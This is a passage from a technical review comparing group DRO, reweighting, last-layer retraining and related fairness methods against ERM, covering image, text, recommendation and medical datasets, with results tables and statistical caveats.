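| CelebA | Reweighting | 91.9 | 89.7 | 63.2 | 7.9 |
| CelebA | Last-layer retraining | 91.9 | 90.4 | 63.2 | 8.9 |
| CivilComments | ERM | 85.4 | 63.7 | 57.8 | 8.1 |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 81.8 | 70.6 | 49.6 | 12.2 |
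| CivilComments | Reweighting | 82.5 | 72.5 | 50.8 | 12.0 |
| CivilComments | Last-layer retraining | 83.3 | 69.6 | 52.3 | 16.6 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points on CelebA and 3.6 on CivilComments. On both datasets, fixed weights that made the groups count equally lowered it slightly less and gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy. The differences between the three robust methods are small, however. If the CelebA test photographs have the same mix as the training data, fewer than 200 show blond men, so each worst-group figure has a standard error of two to three points. Yang and colleagues also selected these models by their worst-group accuracy on the test data, so all the worst-group figures are somewhat too high.

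Precision and calibration both got worse. Judging from the CelebA figures, group DRO recognised about 96% of blond people, up from 91% with ERM, and correctly labelled about 91% of everyone else, down from 96%. It was no better at ranking photographs by how likely they were to show a blond person, with an AUC of 98.1% against 98.4% for ERM. This suggests that some of the gain for blond men comes from labelling more people blond, which a lower decision threshold would also do.

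By the same arithmetic, group DRO caught an estimated 77% of toxic comments in CivilComments, compared with 70% for ERM, and wrongly flagged an estimated 17% of harmless ones, compared with 11%. About half of the comments it flagged were harmless. Average accuracy is lower for every method here than in the *WILDS* results, probably because this version of the data contains only comments that mention an identity. If so, the extra harmless comments that group DRO flags all mention an identity, and wrongly flagging such comments is one of the harms the task is meant to detect.

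With every group weighted equally, group DRO raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.6% on CelebA, but only from 77.7% to 78.5% on CivilComments. On CelebA, the model apparently relied less on gender, which helped blond men far more than it hurt the other groups. On CivilComments, where group and label are only weakly related, group DRO mostly moved errors from one group to another.

Yang and colleagues found that across models, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-class precision and worse calibration, and they call the trade-off fundamental. If a classifier's ability to tell a rare class from a common one is fixed, catching more of the rare class does lower precision. A model that learned better features could catch more of the rare class with higher precision, and larger pretraining datasets did raise worst-group accuracy in their tests. Whether the loss of precision matters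 depends on the use. A moderator can check a wrongly flagged comment in a minute, but if software deletes flagged comments automatically, the error silences the person who wrote it.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining, which refits only a network's final classifier on a small balanced set, is the strongest of the alternatives that need little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues compared it with group DRO's published results. The table shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy weighted by the training data's group proportions, both in percent.

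| Data | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |

On the two datasets about people, retraining did as well as group DRO for the worst group but lost about 1.7 points more in average accuracy. Yang and colleagues, however, found that retraining had slightly higher average accuracy on both datasets, so there is no clear difference in how much average accuracy the two methods lose.

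Last-layer retraining works worst when a group has very few examples. On NICO++, which has 25 validation images for each combination of object and setting, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 23.7% and average accuracy from 84.5% to 75.6%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on realistic medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

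### Small datasets with strong shortcuts

The standard benchmarks have thousands of training examples. Delzer and Bender designed their comparison to resemble medical and other safety-critical work, using small image datasets with too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. A shortcut matched the label very closely in both the training and the validation data. Delzer and Bender ran the methods that depend on group labels twice, once with true labels and once with labels from a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the model.

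Group DRO and last-layer retraining generally did worse than methods that use explanations of the model's decisions. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds copies of the training images, changed just enough to flip the model's answer, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The clustering tool often failed to find the groups when the shortcut was complex or the minority was very small.

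The result concerns shortcuts only. Delzer and Bender applied every correction to a model that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use group DRO from the start of training. Creating new images also adds information about the minority that reweighting can't, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Recommendations

Recommender systems have gaps between groups that come from group size and difficulty rather than a shortcut. In *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which item a user will choose next from their earlier choices. They used records from the online shop Retailrocket (22,178 users) and the film-rating site MovieLens (6,040 users). They grouped users by how many popular items they chose (niche, diverse or popular) and, separately, by the length of their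 history (short, medium or long), not by demographics.

The researchers compared ERM with group DRO, a variant called streaming DRO that smooths each group's loss over time, and CVaR, which needs no group labels. They scored each list of 20 recommendations by the position of the user's actual next item. First place scores 1, second 0.63, third 0.5, and a list without the item scores 0. The table gives the results for Retailrocket with popularity groups of equal size in the training data.

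| Training | Niche | Diverse | Popular | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.214 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| Group DRO | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.248 | 0.230 |
| Streaming DRO | 0.214 | 0.215 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| CVaR | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.239 |

CVaR improved the score for every group, and by 6% overall, so there was no loss of accuracy. Group DRO helped the worst-served group very little, and the best-served group gained most. On MovieLens all three methods had a smaller advantage over ERM, scoring 0.201 overall compared with 0.196, and group DRO did better than CVaR with some groupings.

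Surprisingly, a method aimed at the worst-off beat ERM on average, perhaps partly because ERM does not minimise the average used to judge it. Training minimises the log loss over a user's whole history, while the score depends only on the rank of the last item. The researchers also chose each DRO method's settings by the overall score, which favours versions that keep the average high. They tried ten values of α for CVaR and five step sizes for each of the other two methods. ERM ignores groups, yet its overall score on Retailrocket varied from 0.223 to 0.229 across the experiments, so a gain of 0.005 for group DRO could be chance. CVaR scored consistently higher than ERM, from 0.237 to 0.241.

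CVaR has done well in recommendation but poorly in classification, where wrong labels and outliers often distort its training. In Yang and colleagues' comparison without group labels, its average worst-group accuracy was 57.8%, below ERM's 59.9%. One untested explanation is that a recommender choosing among thousands of items is far from fitting its training data, so high losses are common and a few odd records may distort training less.

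Group DRO's results also depended on which groups the developer chose. When Acharya and colleagues gave every user both a popularity group and a history group, training on the history groups raised the overall score from 0.223 to 0.236, while training on the popularity groups raised it only to 0.230. Even users with niche tastes did better with the history groups, at 0.224 compared with 0.216.

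## Measured costs on clinical records and medical images

In medicine, training for the worst-served group has mostly brought no benefit. On hospital records, group DRO predicted about as well as ERM or slightly worse, on average and for the worst-served patients. On medical images, it has helped when a known visual cue misled the model, but not reliably otherwise. When researchers narrowed gaps between groups at one hospital, the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals.

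### Predicting death, long stays and readmission

Pfohl and colleagues tested these methods on five prediction tasks. They used records from before admission to predict whether each of 212,140 Stanford patients would die in hospital, stay at least seven days, or return within 30 days. They also predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of the stay in two intensive-care databases, one from a Boston hospital (21,139 patients) and one from hospitals across the United States (30,680).

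They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time. The baseline was pooled ERM, a single model trained on all patients, with its settings and stopping point chosen by average loss. They compared it with four alternatives:

- a separate model for each group;
- ERM with equal numbers from each group in every training batch;
- ERM with the settings and stopping point chosen by the worst group's loss or AUC;
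- group DRO in five versions, which compare the groups by raw loss, by loss with one of three adjustments, or by AUC.

With few exceptions, none of these methods beat pooled ERM for any group. For predicting deaths at Stanford, pooled ERM had an AUC of 0.827 and a calibration error of 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Group DRO improved only the calibration error for patients aged 75 to 90, which fell from 0.0068 to 0.0031. When the groups were age bands, group DRO lowered AUC and worsened calibration, especially for younger patients. The version that compared groups by AUC worsened performance the most, and the version that subtracted a baseline for how common death was in each group worsened it the least.

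The gain in calibration could easily be due to chance. Three performance measures in each of 13 groups give 39 comparisons between each method and pooled ERM. Even if a method changed nothing, about two of the 39 would appear significant at the 95% level, one of them in the method's favour.

The simpler alternatives did little better. Balanced sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients by 0.0035, and separate models reduced it by about 0.003 for the two youngest age groups. Choosing the ERM model by worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but also raised the overall calibration error. AUC clearly improved only for women and patients of "other" race or ethnicity, and neither was the worst-served group.

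For long stays, separate models and some versions of DRO improved overall calibration but not loss. For readmission, nothing improved on pooled ERM. In both intensive-care databases, pooled ERM was best overall and for every group, with few exceptions. Pfohl and colleagues found that the alternatives based on ERM usually did better than DRO and needed less tuning.

### Could a different test have favoured DRO?

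Pfohl and colleagues put DRO at a disadvantage in one respect by reusing the network settings that worked best for ERM, though they did search again over the stopping and sampling rules. Stronger regularisation might have reduced the harm to younger patients, because a model can easily overfit the few deaths among them.

It probably would not have produced a large gain. Regularisation made group DRO work on images because the networks had fitted every training example, and deaths are much harder to fit. Predicting the same risk for every Stanford patient would give a log loss of about 0.102, and pooled ERM only reduced it to 0.090 on new patients. Since training stopped when the loss on held-out patients stopped improving, the training loss was probably well above zero too. The separate models and the balanced models also failed, even though they did get a full search over network settings.

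A more likely reason for the result is that the Stanford features included age, sex, race and ethnicity, which a flexible network can use to fit a different pattern to each group. Singh and colleagues proved that when a model can do this fully, ERM already gives every group the lowest training loss available. Group DRO might have made more difference in a model without demographic inputs.

Grouping patients by one attribute at a time could have hidden a problem that affects only, say, older Black women. Training on such combinations would be difficult because some would contain very few deaths. Pfohl and colleagues also did not put patients who died and patients who survived in separate groups. Separating them would probably have raised worst-group accuracy a lot, as it did for Martinez and colleagues on intensive-care notes, but much of that gain would have come from predicting death more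 often.

The study also had too few deaths to detect small gains in small groups. The 95% interval for a change in AUC was about ±0.7 points for women, with about 490 deaths in the test data, and ±1.2 points for the "other" group, with about 180. By the same pattern, it would be roughly ±2.6 points for Black patients, with about 41 deaths. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit for women or men unlikely, but it could have missed a gain of one or two points for Black patients.

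### Chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared ERM with nine alternatives, including group DRO, adversarially reweighted learning and balanced sampling. They used about 376,000 X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and 223,000 from Stanford (CheXpert), and trained networks to predict whether an image showed a collapsed lung, a fracture or no disease. They chose every method's settings by worst-group AUC on validation data. No method significantly beat ERM with balanced sampling for the worst group on any measure. Balanced sampling sometimes beat ordinary ERM, particularly on AUC.

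This was a limited test of group DRO because the researchers tried only three step sizes for the group weights. It is also not fully independent of the hospital-records study, since the two teams share several members.

Four of the methods were designed to equalise error rates between groups. Zhang and colleagues examined three of them by gradually increasing the penalty for unequal rates. The gaps closed, but no group's performance improved. Whenever a model detected more true cases, it also produced more false alarms, and at the strongest penalties AUC and calibration were much worse than under ERM.

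Some of the gaps may reflect wrong labels. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist on the team read 1,200 reports that the program had marked as showing no disease, only 64.1% of them showed no disease. The program was least reliable for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst, and most reliable for those aged 18 to 40. Group DRO would therefore tend to put more weight on a group whose high loss comes partly from wrong labels, and the test labels have the same errors.

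### A benchmark of ten imaging datasets

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) gave group DRO a better chance in *MEDFAIR*. They tested 11 algorithms on ten datasets of X-rays, skin photographs, eye images, and CT and MRI scans, training more than 7,000 models. They gave each algorithm 20 tuning runs for every combination of dataset and grouping. For group DRO, they searched over the learning rate, the group adjustment and penalties up to 0.1, the strength that had worked on CelebA.

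No algorithm was significantly better than ERM on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups. The table shows some individual results for group DRO, as AUC in percent. The overall AUC can be lower than every group's, because it also depends on how people in different groups rank against each other.

| Images | Groups | ERM, overall | Group DRO, overall | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
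|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, 222,793 X-rays | Age | 88.1 | 84.9 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| CheXpert | Sex | 88.1 | 86.3 | 88.1 | 86.2 |
| CheXpert | Race | 87.9 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR, 370,955 X-rays | Age | 86.4 | 83.5 | 81.1 | 78.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 86.5 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race | 86.3 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 84.9 |
| Skin lesions, 9,948 photographs | Age | 90.0 | 89.3 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
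| Skin lesions | Sex | 85.2 | 87.0 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| Alzheimer's disease, 550 brain scans | Age | 91.2 | 84.0 | 92.4 | 72.7 |
| Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 81.4 | 92.1 | 78.5 | 90.7 |

On the two large X-ray datasets, group DRO lowered the overall AUC in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.2 points, and the worst group's AUC in five. On the brain scans, it raised the worst group's AUC by 12 points when patients were grouped by sex but lowered it by 20 when they were grouped by age, so reporting only the comparison by sex would have made it look very successful. The test set had only about 110 scans, so chance probably explains much of both changes.

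Choosing the ERM model by worst-group AUC instead of overall AUC significantly improved worst-group results across the datasets without significantly worsening overall results. On the large X-ray datasets, the gain was less than 0.6 points. Gains were larger on small datasets, such as 8 points for lung scans grouped by age, but that test set had only about 60 people.

The algorithm that ranked highest for both overall and worst-group AUC uses no group labels. It averages the network's parameters over many training steps, which tends to improve performance on new data. Its lead over ERM was not statistically significant, and Zong and colleagues note that such general methods can widen gaps between groups even when they improve results for every group. They suspect the fairness algorithms did poorly because each targets one cause of unfairness, while real datasets combine small groups, wrong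 labels, shortcuts and differences in how hard a disease is to see.

These results come from a small network, chosen to avoid overfitting, so they may not hold for the large pretrained models now common in medical imaging. *FairMedFM* (2024) similarly benchmarks 20 such models on 17 datasets, and describes work on making these models fairer as still at an early stage.

### Skin lesions with a known shortcut

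Group DRO has done better on medical images when the researchers knew what was misleading the model. Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, trained models to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs where bandages appeared almost only beside benign ones. They digitally added bandages to some malignant lesions, so that 100 of about 15,000 training images showed a malignant lesion with a bandage. They defined the groups by diagnosis and whether a bandage was present.

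They also used a dataset with no planted cue, grouped by the 18 combinations of skin type and diagnosis. Malignant lesions were more common in the photographs of lighter skin. The table gives accuracy for the first dataset and AUC for the second, both in percent.

| Training | Bandages, average | Bandages, worst group | Skin types, average | Skin types, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.3 | 55.6 | 81.0 | 61.7 |
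| Fixed equal weights | 79.3 | 59.3 | 80.3 | 67.3 |
| Group DRO | 84.6 | 76.0 | 80.0 | 64.0 |
| Group DRO with group adjustment | 86.6 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 64.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 87.1 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 66.0 |

The averages count every group equally, which favours the robust methods. Still, group DRO with the adjustment raised accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages from 55.6% to 80.3%, while average accuracy over the other three groups stayed at about 89%.

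The adjustment mattered because the network quickly fitted the 100 unusual images. Once their training loss fell, group DRO without the adjustment moved its weight to the groups without bandages.

On the second dataset, group DRO raised the AUC for malignant lesions on the darkest skin from 0.81 to 0.85, or 0.88 with the adjustment. This gain is valuable because missing a cancer is the worst error. But a different group performed worst, and its gain of two to three points was smaller than the variation between runs. Average AUC fell by one point, or three with the adjustment. Kumar and colleagues conclude that weighting by loss works poorly when a shortcut is not the only reason a group does badly.

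### Do fairness gains carry over to other hospitals?

Hospitals often use models developed elsewhere. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, later published in *Nature Medicine*), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model that is fair at one hospital remains fair at another. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays to identify fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or the absence of any disease. They used ERM, group DRO and four other algorithms, with 12 settings each, and measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often a model missed disease.

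At the Boston hospital, the rate at which the ERM model missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Group DRO and a method that removes demographic information from the network's features closed this gap, with a similar overall AUC.

This is consistent with the earlier X-ray studies, which looked for higher worst-group AUC, because a model can close a gap in missed cases by raising its predicted risks for one group without getting better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. The side effects fit this explanation. Among the models that predicted the absence of disease, those with smaller gaps in missed cases tended to have larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85 for age groups and −0.64 for race). Fairer models also had lower average precision, a measure of how many flagged cases are correct across all decision thresholds.

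Yang and colleagues then applied the models to X-rays from hospitals elsewhere in the United States, in Spain and in Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. For 16 combinations of disease and grouping, they calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap in the new data. It was negative in five, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. It was positive but below 0.5 in three more, and it was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age.

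In one example, a model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without disease wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, opening a gap of about three points that the developer could not have foreseen from the Stanford data.

The models that were fairest in new settings were often those whose internal features contained the least demographic information. A developer can measure this at the original hospital by checking how well a simple classifier predicts patients' age, sex or race from the features. The correlations combine all six algorithms, so they don't show whether fairness gains from group DRO carry over better or worse than gains from the other algorithms. There is also less evidence on race, because only the Boston and Stanford datasets record it.

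Zong and colleagues also tested their models across hospitals and scanner types, and again no method significantly beat ERM. Some methods that ranked above ERM on the original data ranked below it on the new data.

### A reported gain in stroke diagnosis

*FAST-CAD* (Sha, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain from group DRO in detecting strokes from video and speech. Its system combines group DRO with a method that removes information about age, gender and posture from the network's features. The system performed best both on average, with an AUC of 92.5%, and for the worst-served of 12 groups, women over 60 who were lying down, with an AUC of 90.8%.

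The 2,430 patients in the main experiment were digital humans rendered with video-game software. Neurologists shown a mix of real and rendered samples identified fewer than 5% as artificial, so the videos look realistic. But the researchers decided how each group's symptoms would appear, so the data can't show how strokes really differ between groups.

Most of the comparisons are with other stroke or video systems that differ from the new one in many ways, so the more informative test is the one that removes only group DRO. Without it, average AUC fell from 92.5% to 91.5%, less than the variation between runs, while the gap between the best- and worst-served groups rose from 3.1 to 5.9 points. The comparison does not include choosing the model by worst-group performance, which had helped ERM in the imaging benchmark.

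The smallest group had only 74 members, half of them with strokes. Even if all 74 contributed to its AUC of about 91%, the standard error is nearly four points, which is larger than the 2.8-point improvement in the gap. The researchers also split the data only into training and test sets, so any settings they chose by comparing results may have been tuned to the test data.

Sha and colleagues also tested the system on 860 people recorded with ordinary cameras in home settings. Its AUC was 85.1% on average and 81.9% for the worst group, compared with 72.8% and 65.4% for an earlier stroke system. This is better evidence that the whole system is useful, but they do not isolate group DRO's contribution here.

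### More patients or better measurements

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants better predictions for a particular group may need to collect more data on that group, or record features that make the outcome easier to predict. Their results by age suggest when each would help. The table gives the approximate number of deaths in the Stanford data, calculated from the death rates, and the AUC of pooled ERM with its 95% interval.

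| Age | Patients | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 24,638 | 170 | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) |
| 30–45 | 47,177 | 289 | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| 45–55 | 28,847 | 516 | 0.82 (0.78–0.85) |
| 55–65 | 37,717 | 947 | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) |
| 65–75 | 38,555 | 1,122 | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) |
| 75–90 | 35,206 | 1,436 | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |

The youngest and oldest groups have the same AUC, probably for different reasons. The model had few deaths to learn from among patients under 30, so more records might help. The oldest group has the most deaths, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely cause. Records from before admission may contain too little about how ill an 80-year-old is on arrival. Adding measurements taken on the day, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, would be more promising than adding more of the same records. Zong and colleagues give a similar example from dermatology, where low contrast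 makes many lesions harder to recognise on darker skin even in a balanced dataset. They suggest better imaging devices as well as more representative samples.

In Rolf and colleagues' formula, the part of a group's risk that depends on its own sample size shrinks as $n_g^{-p}$. If $p$ is one half, halving that part takes four times as many examples. For the 8,189 Black patients at Stanford, that would mean about 24,600 more. A hospital that collected records without regard to race would need about 850,000 patients in total to reach that number, so it would do better to seek out Black patients.

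The same formula implies that an additional record reduces risk most in groups with few records, because the reduction is proportional to $n_g^{-(p+1)}$. White patients outnumber Black patients by 13.6 to one in these data. If the formula's other constants are the same for both groups, one more Black patient reduces the risk for Black patients about 50 times as much as one more white patient reduces it for white patients. This ignores how much each group's records improve predictions for the other group, which may be a lot.

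Evidence from X-rays is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing a group's share of the training images often made the model worse for that group. But the model that Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned to detect fluid around the lungs did not benefit from X-rays of older patients. A model trained to detect something else might.

Where new records are hard to get, Pfohl and colleagues suggest pretraining on large datasets, or training one model across several hospitals without moving the records. Alloula and colleagues propose first measuring how differently the existing model represents the group and everyone else. If the difference is small, collecting more examples from the group will probably not help that group. They warn that organisations could misuse such findings to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups, and that estimates from small samples are unreliable.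 They therefore recommend repeating the check in several experiments and consulting specialists in the field.
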